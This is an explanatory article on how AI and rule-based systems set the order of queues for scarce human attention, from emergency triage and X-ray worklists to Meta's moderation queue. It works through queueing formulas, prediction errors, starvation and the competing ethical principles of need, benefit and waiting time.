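# AI that sets the order of a queue for scarce human attention

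## What does it mean for an AI to decide who gets human attention first?

A queue for human attention forms when cases arrive faster than staff can handle them, as when patients wait for a doctor, applicants for a caseworker, or reported posts for a moderator. The simplest rule is first come, first served, but many services depart from it because some cases cannot wait. Hospitals, for example, have long sorted patients by urgency, which they call triage. Software now does part of this sorting. It estimates something about each case, such as the chance that a patient will need intensive care, and moves the case up or down accordingly. A person still does the work, but the software influences how soon that person reaches each case and, in an overloaded service, whether anyone reaches it.

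### From the front door to the doctor

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three emergency departments in one American health system introduced between May 2021 and April 2023. Several of the paper's authors work for the group that sells the tool. When a man arrives short of breath, a triage nurse records his age and sex, how he arrived, his main complaint, his existing medical problems and his vital signs, such as pulse and oxygen saturation. A model, which is a program that has learned from past cases which facts tend to go with which outcomes, then uses this record to estimate three probabilities: that he will die in hospital or need intensive care, that he will need emergency surgery, and that he will need a hospital bed at all.

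These probabilities are scores, which are numbers attached to cases. The department needs a rule to turn scores into priorities, and here it uses a set of thresholds. A high enough probability of critical care or emergency surgery leads to a recommended level of 1 or 2, and the probability of admission sorts everyone else into levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommended level and a short written explanation within seconds, then assigns whichever level she thinks is right.

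The five levels are priority categories, meaning that patients in a higher-priority level go ahead of those in a lower one. If our patient gets a 1 or a 2, a clinician sees him at once. With a 3, he joins the ordinary waiting room, where waits tend to be longest. Levels 4 and 5 often lead to a fast track, a separate stream for simple cases, so a man with a sprained wrist may go home before someone with a more worrying complaint has seen a doctor. After the three departments adopted the tool, the share of visits in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Much of the change was therefore in which line patients joined, as well as their place in it. Because the comparison is between the months before and after adoption, other changes may have contributed.

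Most American emergency departments assign the same five levels without a model. By a 2019 count, 94% of them use the Emergency Severity Index, a hand-written procedure set out in the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse works through four steps in a fixed order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, counting several blood tests as one kind but a blood test and a chest X-ray as two. None means level 5, one means level 4, and more than one means level 3. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs and reconsiders the level if, for instance, an adult's pulse is above 100. The index and the trained model produce the same kind of output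 and differ in whether people or training determined how much each fact counts. The association cites studies in which nurses using the index assigned the correct level 59% of the time, which helps to explain the interest in software.

Within a category, the order usually depends on time. Australia's home-care programme releases funding by priority category (urgent, high, medium or standard) and then by date of approval, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025). Categories don't always have a target wait. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales set a time within which a physician should see patients at each level, but the Emergency Severity Index does not.

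### Why order matters only under pressure

Capacity is the number of cases that staff can handle in a given time. On a quiet night with three free doctors and two patients, both patients see a doctor immediately, so their order doesn't matter. If six patients are waiting for one doctor who spends twenty minutes with each, moving the last patient to the front saves that person 100 minutes and makes each of the other five wait 20 minutes longer. The doctor's capacity is the same, and the ranking only changes who waits. Taking the quickest cases first can lower the average wait, but somebody with a slow case then waits longer. Judging a claim that a system gets urgent people help sooner therefore requires knowing who waits longer as a result and whether they can safely do so.

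Many of the services that now use such software are under pressure. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients in England sent family doctors about 2.7 million online requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. If requests exceed capacity for a few hours, the people at the bottom of the queue wait a few hours, but if this continues month after month, the queue never clears and they may never reach the front, because new cases keep coming in above them. A low rank is then hard to tell from a refusal, even though nobody has refused their requests.

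Staff under pressure can also be tempted to change the score. The Emergency Nurses Association describes it as "dangerous but not uncommon" for colleagues to push a triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is full. It dropped some wording from the 2023 edition of its index partly because nurses had been choosing levels to fit the available beds. The level should reflect the patient's risk, not how many patients staff can see that day. Mixing the two obscures both, because a crowded department that downgrades its patients appears in the records to have fewer seriously ill people.

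### Ordering, gating and routing

Software that people loosely call triage can do three jobs. Ordering means deciding which case goes next among those already waiting for the same staff. Gating means deciding whether a case enters the queue at all, as when a hotline worker closes a call without opening an investigation. Routing means deciding which kind of staff or service takes the case, such as a pharmacist or a doctor.

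The terms overlap in practice. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, note that people in England's National Health Service (NHS) sometimes use "care navigation", "access triage" and "demand management" interchangeably, although triage strictly concerns urgency. One tool also often does several of these jobs. The emergency department's five levels, for example, order patients and route some of them to the fast track. The same act can also be described differently depending on the point of view. If an app sends someone with a cough to a pharmacy, the health service has routed that person, but from the family doctor's point of view he never joined the queue.

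Ordering a queue is worth distinguishing from deciding who gets into it, because the mistakes are noticed in different ways. If a system ranks an urgent case too low, which clinicians call under-triage, the patient waits too long, but as long as the queue keeps moving, a staff member eventually opens the file and may notice. If the system wrongly keeps a case out, no one is due to look at it, so the mistake goes unnoticed unless the person comes back or gets worse where someone can see.

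### Advice and binding orders

In the American emergency departments, the software recommends a level and the nurse may assign a different one, which is called an override. Other systems don't allow overrides. In Australia's aged-care assessments, an assessor who has met the applicant cannot change the automated outcome even when she judges it clinically inappropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised this practice in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

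A good deal of software falls between these two. Shaw and colleagues write that in the NHS a human still reviews the final decision when AI helps with triage. This is more reassuring in some queues than in others. A triage nurse meets every patient, so she can disagree with the AI about each of them. A member of staff working down a sorted list of several hundred requests can only correct the placements she reaches. Until someone reaches a case near the bottom, a suggested order has much the same effect on it as a binding one.

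This discussion covers queues in which people want to be near the front, such as those for care or housing. Tax audits, fraud checks and safety inspections also use ranked lists, but people would rather be last on those, so they gain by looking like a lower priority to the system.

### Where software ranked cases in 2025 and 2026

Emergency departments mostly use triage scales written by people, and some sites have added trained models. Nine pilot departments in Shanghai had such a system by mid-2025. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes how it takes vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the text of the patient's complaint and recommends one of four triage levels to the nurse. Researchers have also tested language models. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues,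 2026) evaluated several of them on the past cases of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital.

Radiology departments keep a worklist of scans that still need a written report. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested a trained model at five NHS hospital trusts in England. The software checks each chest X-ray for 29 kinds of abnormality, and on randomly chosen days it flagged suspicious scans on the worklist so that staff could report them first. Someone still has to decide which abnormalities get priority. Published systems have typically left that to expert clinical judgement, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (March 2026), so the order depends on a hand-written rule as well as the trained model. The same paper reports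 that England takes more than 8 million chest X-rays a year, and that only 1.4% of those requested by family doctors involve lung cancer. Half of England's trusts had AI for chest X-rays by June 2026 and all should have it by 2029, according to the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*. The government describes the software as a "second pair of eyes" for the radiologist, however, and does not say how many trusts let it reorder the worklist.

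England uses both old and new methods to handle requests to family doctors. NHS 111, the national advice service by phone and web, follows fixed rules and may send people to a higher level of care than they need when information is short. Newer products often combine trained models with clinical rules, Shaw and colleagues write. The biggest plan is for the NHS App. In July 2026, NHS England confirmed in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* that an AI triage tool would reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all of the app's users by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a service or self-care advice, or gives clinicians the information to set priorities themselves. NHS England did not specify in the announcement what kind of model the tool uses.

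At the Sussex practice that first tried the tool, the number of people queueing on the phone fell by 29%, but some of that queue may have moved online. Pulse pointed out in *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand had shifted from phone to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell. Researchers from Oxford's Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences are studying a related system at the same practice until August 2027. The system combines a short text chat with the patient's medical record and an existing complexity score, and gives staff a summary, which they use to decide who needs care that day.

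Some software already does more than write summaries. Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026) reports that a product called Smart Triage lets more than a million patients choose an appointment at any hour, presumably without a receptionist looking at the request first. There is little evidence on AI-supported triage in general practice. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies, 19 of which took place in emergency departments or hospitals. None used real patient data from a family doctor's surgery.

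Home care and housing rely more on written rules. Australia's home-care categories come from fixed rules applied to what an assessor records. English councils commonly place applicants for social housing in bands and order each band by date, much as the Australian programme does. In the United States, many homelessness services have ranked people with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire whose designers chose the points for each answer. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania replaced it in 2020 with a model trained on county records to predict harms such as jail bookings and psychiatric hospital stays.

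The same county introduced a trained model at its child-protection hotline in 2016. Its score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years. Staff weigh the score when they decide whether to send an investigator, so the model mainly helps with gating. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that offers counselling by text message, uses a trained model to order the queue itself. People whose first messages suggest the highest risk of suicide go ahead of those who wrote earlier.

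Platform moderation combines gating, routing and ordering in one pipeline. *How review teams work* (Meta, 2024) describes trained models that remove much of the content that breaks Meta's rules before any person sees it. Meta sends posts that the models can't classify confidently, such as a remark between acquaintances that may be bullying, to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. Each reviewer works through an assigned queue, which Meta orders by a formula that weighs how severe a violation would be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

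## How does a system turn predictions into an order?

The simplest rule for turning predictions into an order uses two priority categories. A model flags some cases, such as chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, and staff take those before the rest. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, lets us calculate how much sooner staff reach the flagged cases and how much later they reach the others.

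### The arithmetic of two categories

Suppose one clinician spends an average of 10 minutes on each case. Cases arrive at random, some take far longer than others, and together they keep her busy 90% of the time. If she sees people in order of arrival, they wait 90 minutes on average. The wait is long even though she is free a tenth of the day, because random arrivals come in bunches and she has so little slack that each bunch takes a long time to clear.

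Now a model flags cases that take up 20% of her time. She always finishes her current case, then takes the flagged case that has waited longest, and turns to the others only when no flagged case is left. Flagged cases now wait 11.25 minutes on average and the rest wait 112.5. Flagged cases are two in nine of the total, so the average over all cases is still (2 × 11.25 + 7 × 112.5) ÷ 9 = 90 minutes.

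The general formula is in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities*. Counting categories from the top, the average wait in category p is

W(p) = R ÷ [(1 − S(p−1)) × (1 − S(p))]

S(p) is the share of the clinician's time that category p and all the categories above it take up, and S(0) is zero. R is the average time a new arrival must wait for the clinician to finish the case in hand, counting zero if she is free. In the example, R is 9 minutes because she is busy 90% of the time and the case in hand has an average of 10 minutes left. That average is 10 minutes rather than 5 because long cases fill more of the day, so a new arrival is more likely to come during one. Flagged cases therefore wait 9 ÷ 0.8 minutes, and the rest wait 9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1) minutes.

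The formula assumes one clinician, random and independent arrivals, a steady average load below 100%, and patients who never give up and leave. Case lengths can follow any distribution. The example uses the textbook exponential distribution, which has many short cases and a few very long ones. If every case took exactly 10 minutes, R would be 4.5 and all the waits would halve. Real departments break most of these assumptions daily, so the exact minutes matter less than the trade-off between the two groups. That trade-off is very general. Under Kleinrock's conservation law, the sum of each category's average wait, weighted by the share of staff time it uses, is the same for any order, provided that staff never sit idle while someone waits and that reordering doesn't change the work.

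An urgent case that the model misses joins the 112.5-minute group, so the patient waits 22.5 minutes longer than without the software. Whether urgent patients gain as a group depends on how many the model catches. If it flagged two cases in nine at random, it would catch 22% of the urgent ones, and their average wait would stay at 90 minutes. If it catches 82%, their average wait falls to just under 30 minutes, but only because most of them wait much less than before, while the other 18% wait longer.

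Flagging more cases catches more of the urgent ones but makes each flag worth less, as the same formula shows.

| Share of the clinician's time taken by flagged cases | Average wait, flagged | Average wait, the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11.25 min | 112.5 min |
| 40% | 15 min | 150 min |
| 60% | 22.5 min | 225 min |
| 80% | 45 min | 450 min |

A high-priority list can fill up with or without a model. Staff often have to assign a priority before any scan exists, and they err towards "urgent". *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) cites emergency settings where staff rank up to 26% of cases too high, which is called over-triage. Once the high-priority list fills up, staff go back to working through it in order of arrival.

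The hospital also has to decide whether a flagged case can interrupt work in progress. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) applies priority-queue mathematics to a single device that flags scans, and assumes that the radiologist puts down a routine scan as soon as a flagged one arrives and returns to it later. In our example, this would cut the average wait for a flagged scan from 11.25 minutes to 2.5, while the other scans would wait an average of 115 minutes, including interruptions. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) describes two options for hospitals that run several devices. They can put every flagged scan in one category, or they can rank the conditions, for instance by placing a blocked brain artery above bleeding around the brain.

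### Weighing the cost of waiting against the time a case takes

Two categories are crude, because cases differ in how much harm a delay does and in how long they take. The c-mu rule accounts for both. Here c is the harm from keeping a case waiting for an hour, and mu (the Greek letter μ) is the service rate, the number of such cases that staff could finish in an hour. Staff take the case with the highest product of c and mu first.

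Case U incurs a penalty of 10 for each hour it waits and takes 30 minutes, so staff could finish two an hour and its score is 10 × 2 = 20. Case R incurs a penalty of only 2 an hour but takes 5 minutes, so staff could finish twelve an hour and its score is 2 × 12 = 24. R goes first, even though it is less urgent, because that order adds less to the total penalty. Serving R first makes U wait an extra 5 minutes, which adds 0.83, while serving U first makes R wait an extra 30 minutes, which adds 1.

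The ranking objective here, the quantity the order should minimise, is the total cost of waiting. Somebody has to choose the costs, and whether they should reflect how badly off a person is or how much the attention would help is a question of values. Even with a high cost on urgent cases, minimising the total can leave an urgent patient behind a run of quick ones. In the example, if another R arrives every few minutes, U may wait for all of them. The Emergency Severity Index avoids this at the top of its scale by ignoring the expected amount of work.

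The basic rule also assumes that the cost of waiting is the same every hour, which is a poor description of a spreading infection. The generalised c-mu rule replaces this fixed hourly cost with the rate at which the cost of waiting is growing at that moment. If U's hourly cost starts at 10 and rises by 4 for every hour it waits, its score reaches 24 after half an hour, and from then on it goes ahead of any R that has just arrived. Mathematicians have proved that this version is the best possible policy in very busy systems, provided the cost of waiting never grows more slowly as time passes.

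### What prediction errors do to the rule

Both versions of the rule assume that staff know each case's true class, but software can only predict it. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies this problem for content moderation, where a classifier sorts posts into classes such as hate speech and each human reviewer works through a queue. The paper proves that applying the rule as if the predicted classes were the true ones is not the best policy, because the harm from a delay depends on whether the post is toxic, not on whether the classifier labelled it toxic.

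Their correction gives each predicted class the average harm that delay causes in the true classes, weighted by how often posts with that label belong to each one. Suppose an hour's delay does 10 units of harm for a terrorist post and 4 for a bullying post, and both take equally long to review. If only 30% of the posts labelled "terrorism" are terrorist and the rest are harmless, an hour's delay does 3 units of harm on average for posts with that label. If 90% of the posts labelled "bullying" are bullying and the rest are harmless, the average is 3.6. The corrected approach therefore puts the bullying label first, whereas the obvious approach puts terrorism first.

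This problem is worst for rare classes. If 100 of 10,000 posts are dangerous, and a classifier flags 90% of them and 5% of the rest, it flags 90 dangerous posts and 495 others. Only about 15% of the flags are correct, even though the classifier's error rates seem reasonable.

In a simulation with ten classes, Lee and colleagues compared their rule with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error. Their one-line rule led to a lower cost of waiting than the best of the 672 network settings they tried. The proof behind the rule assumes that the queue is close to capacity and that the operator has estimated the error rates correctly. Those rates are hard to estimate when people keep inventing new kinds of harmful post. Lee and colleagues also note that two classifiers with the same accuracy can perform very differently once decisions depend on them, and propose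 choosing the one that would lead to the lower total cost of waiting.

### Ranking without a diagnosis

A system could also assign priority without first predicting a class. *Feature-Driven Priority Queuing* (Singh, Gurvich and Van Mieghem, 2026) compares two ways to train a model to prioritise X-rays. In the usual method, the model learns to name the disease, and the system then looks up that disease's priority. In the paper's alternative, the model learns to place the scan directly in a queue, and training penalises it for the harm caused by the resulting waits instead of for wrong diagnoses.

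The two approaches differ most on uncertain scans. Say a model gives an X-ray a 55% chance of being normal and a 45% chance of showing a collapsed lung. If it must give a single label, that label is "normal", and the scan goes to the back of the queue. A model that weighs the harm from delay would move the scan well forward, since a 45% chance of something so dangerous matters more than a certain but mild finding. Correcting the harm from delay assigned to each label, as Lee and colleagues do, wouldn't help this patient, because every scan labelled "normal" would still get the same priority, including those that are almost certainly healthy.

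Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026), a summary from the business school where Gurvich and Van Mieghem teach, describes the test. The researchers asked clinicians to rank 13 lung conditions by urgency, then trained the same image-recognition network both ways and had it sort 112,120 chest X-rays into four queues, from critical to routine. Ranking directly cut the total cost of waiting by more than 30%. In their mathematical model, the two approaches do equally well only if the diagnoses are always right.

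The 30% reduction was measured in a simulation, and it is a reduction in a penalty that depends on how heavily the researchers weighted urgent cases, not in minutes or deaths. Judging from the design, I think ranking directly also has a practical drawback. With a system that identifies the disease first, a hospital can move a condition up the list by editing a table. With direct ranking, it may have to retrain its model, and the radiologist gets a position in the queue without a finding to check.

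### Cases that never reach the front

In a queue with strict categories, low-ranked cases can wait indefinitely, which operations researchers call starvation. This follows from the formula above once demand exceeds capacity. Suppose urgent cases would fill 30% of the staff's time, standard cases 80% and low-priority cases 10%. Urgent cases still get prompt attention, but the backlog of standard cases grows without limit because only 70% of the staff's time is left for them. In the long run, low-priority cases get no attention, even though they would need only 10% of the staff's time.

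Starvation is most dangerous when some of the people at the back of the queue are there by mistake. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated the X-ray worklist of a university hospital in Hamburg. They used the hospital's real rates of scanning and reporting, about a million virtual X-rays, and neural networks that looked for eight findings. In order of arrival, the report on a collapsed lung took 80.1 minutes on average and 890 minutes at worst. When the software sorted the list by urgency, the average fell to 35.6 minutes but the worst case rose to 1,178 minutes, almost 20 hours. At that setting the network missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and some of those scans went to the end of the list.

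Setting the network to miss only 5% of collapsed lungs didn't help. It raised so many false alarms that the average time for a collapsed lung rose slightly, to 36.7 minutes, and the worst case was 1,293. It did help to set a maximum wait, after which any scan moved to the front whatever the software had found. The worst case for a collapsed lung fell to 979 minutes, and the average rose only to 38.5. Normal scans took 114.4 minutes on average, against 80.2 in order of arrival, so most of the gain came from making healthy patients wait longer.

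The networks date from 2020, and newer ones may miss fewer cases, but any case they miss still goes to the back of the list. A more important limit is that the simulated radiologist cleared the whole list once a day. In a service that never catches up, every case eventually passes the maximum wait, and the list gradually moves back towards order of arrival.

A gentler remedy is to let priority grow with time. Urgent cases might gain four points per minute of waiting and routine cases one, so a routine case that has waited 40 minutes has the same priority as an urgent one that has waited 10. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, designers can adjust these growth rates to set the ratio between the average waits of different categories. Staff can also reserve a fixed share of their time for the lower categories, an option Facebook tested for its moderators.

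### Meta's review queue, step by step

Meta's queue for human moderators combines nearly all of these ideas. The company, then called Facebook, used to have reviewers go through users' reports in chronological order. In 2020, *How We Review Content*, by two of its directors, King and Gotimer, explained that AI now ranked posts flagged by users or software, and that reviewers would be less likely to see reports of minor violations that few people were viewing. The three factors in Meta's formula, severity, virality and likelihood of violation, are also its stated priorities (what an operator has publicly said should decide who goes first), according to a page Meta updated in November 2024.

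Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, show how the company turned those three factors into a number. Most of them worked at Meta. They define the "integrity value" of reviewing a post as

(predicted future views + a constant) × severity

Meta assigns a severity number to each type of violation, and a harmless post has a severity of zero. The constant keeps severe posts from ranking low merely because few people will see them. To use invented numbers, suppose a mild violation of severity 1 will get 100,000 views and a post of severity 500 will get 50. Without the constant, they score 100,000 and 25,000. Adding a constant of 1,000 to each view count changes the scores to 101,000 and 525,000, so the severe post goes first.

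Nobody knows how severe a post is until a person reviews it, so the system has to predict its severity. Many models each score how likely the post is to contain one kind of violation, such as nudity or hate speech. Their scores aren't comparable, because 0.8 from one model may usually mean a serious violation while 0.8 from another usually means no violation. Meta's system therefore calibrates them. It divides each model's scores into ranges and gives each range a multiplier based on what reviewers decided about earlier posts in that range. The post's highest calibrated score becomes its predicted severity.

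Reviewers make decisions only on posts the system sends them. If an unproven model gives its posts low scores, they stay low in the queue and the company never finds out whether they were harmful. Meta therefore uses a bandit algorithm, a method that balances using what is already known against trying things out to learn more. It adds a bonus to the most uncertain multipliers, so some of the low-ranked posts reach reviewers, and the bonus shrinks as decisions come in. The system updates the multipliers every five minutes and gives older decisions less weight. For example, when users posted racist emojis about Black players after the 2021 European football championship final, staff quickly wrote a new model to catch them. The algorithm can learn how much weight to give such a model, and reduce that weight once the trend has passed.

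The last step adapts the c-mu rule. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks the post whose integrity value is changing fastest, rather than the one with the highest value. This is meant to send reviewers where a delay does the most harm. Each minute of delay on a post that is spreading now allows views that a review could have prevented, while a post that will gain its views slowly can wait.

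Meta tested the bandit system against its previous ranking method in August 2021, in several languages and regions. Reviewers handled about 1.2 million jobs under the old method and 960,000 under the new one. With the same reviewing capacity, integrity value was 13% higher under the new method, and Meta estimated that the old one would have needed 780,000 more hours of human work a year to match it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be almost nothing or about twice the estimate. The test also measured success by the quantity the system was built to maximise, so it is good evidence that the ranking does what Meta designed it to do, but not that users came to less harm.

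### Simulating the queue before changing it

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator for the same queues that Avadhanula and several of his co-authors had worked on earlier. The paper explains that Facebook couldn't simply rely on the mathematics of the c-mu rule, because posts arrive at uneven rates and in greater numbers than reviewers can handle. The harm from a delay also depends on views, which come in bursts, and on severity, which nobody knows in advance. So the simulator replays real past jobs, with their views, their review times and the reviewers' working hours and skills, to show what would have happened under different rules.

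In one example, staff consider moving a queue of posts to a review centre in Texas. The move would raise the share of time that reviewers spend on jobs from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision from 189 seconds to 1,343. Close to full capacity, a little more work causes a lot more waiting, which also explains the 90-minute wait for our clinician.

Staff also used the simulator to set the weight on waiting time. For reports that need a quick decision, they tried a score that adds the predicted chance of escalation to a term that grows as the report waits. With a larger weight on the waiting term, fewer reports miss their deadline, but those that escalate wait longer.

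A strict ranking of queues can starve the lower ones of reviewers. One comparison tested two ways to divide reviewers among three groups of queues, A, B and C, with most of the valuable work in A and C. Under a strict ranking, reviewers finish A before they start B, and B before they start C. Under the alternative, reviewers have a 60% chance of getting a job from A or C and a 40% chance of getting one from B. When reviewers were scarce, the strict ranking prevented more harm because nearly all the effort went to A. With more reviewers, the split did better because they could reach C without first finishing B. A rule that suits an understaffed queue may therefore be wrong after the company hires more people.

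### Sending fewer posts to people

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) argues that the length of the queue should also affect which posts enter it. Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the upper one, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. With fixed thresholds, reviewers get more posts than they can handle on busy days and sit idle on quiet days while the software makes mistakes they could have caught.

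Their algorithm estimates how much harm the software's own decision on a post is likely to do over the time that people will still be looking at it. That includes the harm of removing something innocent. It then compares this figure with the number of similar posts already waiting, which stands for the delay that one more would cause. If a wrong decision would cost an expected 30 units and 20 similar posts are waiting, the post goes to a person. If 50 are waiting, the software decides alone. (The real version puts a weight on the comparison.)

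The software may stop learning about the posts it no longer sends to human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng address this with a small priority lane, which holds one post at a time, for cases whose main value is what a human decision would teach the model. They prove that the extra harm grows only with the square root of the time a post stays in view, whereas relying on software alone, or on people alone, makes it grow in direct proportion to that time. The proof assumes that human reviewers are always right, and the supporting evidence comes from simulations. The method is also a form of gating, so a maximum wait can't protect the posts that the algorithm keeps out of the queue.

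### Meta's queue in 2026

Meta has since moved much further towards letting software decide. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years more advanced AI would take on work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and that the company would rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of the requests for human review that year, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article. The company wanted to pass 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year, as The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) also reports.

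Staff have described the results as a mess. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises interviews from November in which employees told the Guardian about "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff, and software that misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because the average over all posts can improve while results in smaller languages get worse.

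The published formula dates from 2022 and the page on priorities from 2024, so neither shows how Meta now orders the cases that still reach a person. The number of reviewers is also worth checking. If software takes half of the cases and the company halves its reviewers, those who remain are no less busy than before. They may be busier, because the cases left to them are the difficult ones and each takes longer.

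## Whose values does the ranking objective carry?

Each rule in the previous section uses numbers that somebody had to choose, such as the hourly penalty for delay or the severity rating for a type of post. Choosing them means taking a position on who should get attention first, and people disagreed about that long before software sorted queues. Four invented patients, all waiting for one clinician, show how far apart the main positions are.

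| Patient | Risk of serious harm without prompt attention | Risk with it | Benefit (percentage points) | Minutes needed | Benefit per minute | Hours waited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 55% | 5 | 60 | 0.08 | 1 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 20 | 30 | 0.67 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 2% | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 6 |
| D | 5% | 4% | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 30 |

Ranking the patients by need, meaning how badly off each will be without the clinician, gives the order A, B, C, D. Ranking by benefit, meaning how much difference she makes to each, gives B, C, A, D. Ranking by benefit per minute of her time gives C, B, D, A, and ranking by waiting time gives D, C, B, A, the reverse of the order by need. A lottery could produce any of the 24 possible orders, and a rule that favours disadvantaged people depends on information that isn't in the table.

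A more accurate model wouldn't settle which of these orders is right, because the example already assumes that every figure is correct. Better data can sometimes remove a disagreement. If it showed that prompt attention would cut A's risk to 20%, A would have both the greatest need and the greatest benefit. But more data won't help when the principles conflict even with correct figures. Using "medical need" to set the order also takes an ethical judgement, though some people treat it as a purely clinical fact. Clinical facts can establish a patient's prognosis, but not what to do about it. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) write in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that there are "no value-free medical criteria for allocation".

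### Need

Dominique-Jean Larrey, a surgeon in the French army of the 1790s, wrote that his teams always began with the most dangerously wounded, whatever their rank. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, quotes him to support the view that sorting patients is legitimate only insofar as it tracks need. Most people find this view appealing. A has a 60% chance of serious harm, and it seems callous to deal with D first. The sickest people are also probably the worst off overall, since healthier ones may recover unaided or get help later.

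Treating the sickest first can do less good. The clinician spends an hour on A and lowers the risk by 5 points, while B, whom she could have helped far more, waits. Persad and colleagues reject "sickest first" for a further reason. Suppose one patient needs a liver today and another has a slowly progressing disease that will leave him just as ill in a few years. Giving the liver to the first patient seems harmless if there will be another for the second. But if livers are always short, saving the second patient later means taking a liver from somebody else, even though the two patients differed only in when they became so ill.

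This objection depends on the shortage being lasting. Persad and colleagues, writing about organs and vaccines, accept that treating the sickest first makes sense when scarcity is temporary. Scarcity is often temporary in an emergency department that clears its waiting room by morning, because B and C will be seen tonight anyway, but a home-care programme with a permanent backlog has a lasting shortage. The National Disability Authority's *Literature review on the prioritisation of referrals in interdisciplinary teams* (2024), written to inform Irish health service policy on children's disability teams, describes what happens in psychology services that rank by need. People with the lowest need wait longest, lose motivation and may deteriorate, so some eventually qualify for priority because waiting made them worse.

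Need also has to be defined over a period of time. A model that predicts harm over the next day and one that predicts harm over the next five years could rank the two liver patients in opposite orders, even if both were perfectly accurate.

### Benefit

The argument for ranking by benefit is that scarce attention should go where it makes the most difference. If the clinician could see only one of the four patients and faced this choice a hundred times, always choosing B would prevent 20 serious harms, while always choosing A would prevent 5.

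A rule that counts only the size of the improvement doesn't take into account who receives it. Persad and colleagues give the example of an extra year of life, which counts the same whether it goes to someone who has already lived many years or to someone who would otherwise die young. According to the National Disability Authority, ranking by likely gains in psychology services can look arbitrary to staff and patients and leave the people in greatest need on the waiting list. Haustein and Jox (2024), in *Allocation of Treatment Slots in Elective Mental Health Care*, describe the dilemma at a psychiatric day hospital for teenagers. A patient with schizophrenia may suffer severely, improve slowly and recover only in part. A patient with an anxiety disorder may suffer less as long as he avoids what frightens him, such as school, but recover completely after a shorter treatment.

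A ranking objective also depends on whose benefit counts. In *Desempleo y justicia local*, an article about how firms choose whom to lay off, Elster (2003) distinguishes between giving a good to the people who would gain most from it and giving it to the people whose having it would most benefit others. During the Second World War, scarce penicillin went to soldiers with venereal disease, who could soon return to the front, ahead of gravely wounded men whose lives it might have saved. Hospitals rarely reason like this in peacetime, but platforms do it constantly, since a moderator who removes a post that is about to reach a million people is mainly helping the people who would have seen it.

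### Benefit per minute

Suppose the clinician has one hour left, and anyone she doesn't finish treating gets no prompt attention. Treating A takes the whole hour, and over a hundred such hours it prevents 5 serious harms. If she goes by benefit per minute instead, she treats C, B and D in 45 minutes and prevents 29. This reasoning is behind the c-mu rule, and it is hard to dismiss because the extra harms from treating A happen to people who were also waiting.

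The rule is less reliable when time runs out abruptly. If the clinician has exactly 30 minutes left and starts with C, the remaining 25 minutes are too short for B. The clinician can still fit in D, but C and D together prevent 9 harms in a hundred such half-hours, compared with 20 for B alone.

*First Come, First Served?* (John and Millum, 2020) raises a different difficulty with a supermarket example. You are at the till with a full trolley that will take five minutes, and the woman behind you has two items that will take one. Letting her go first would delay you by one minute and save her five, a net saving of four minutes. Most of us would still be furious if she pushed in, but wouldn't feel wronged by an express checkout, which has much the same effect.

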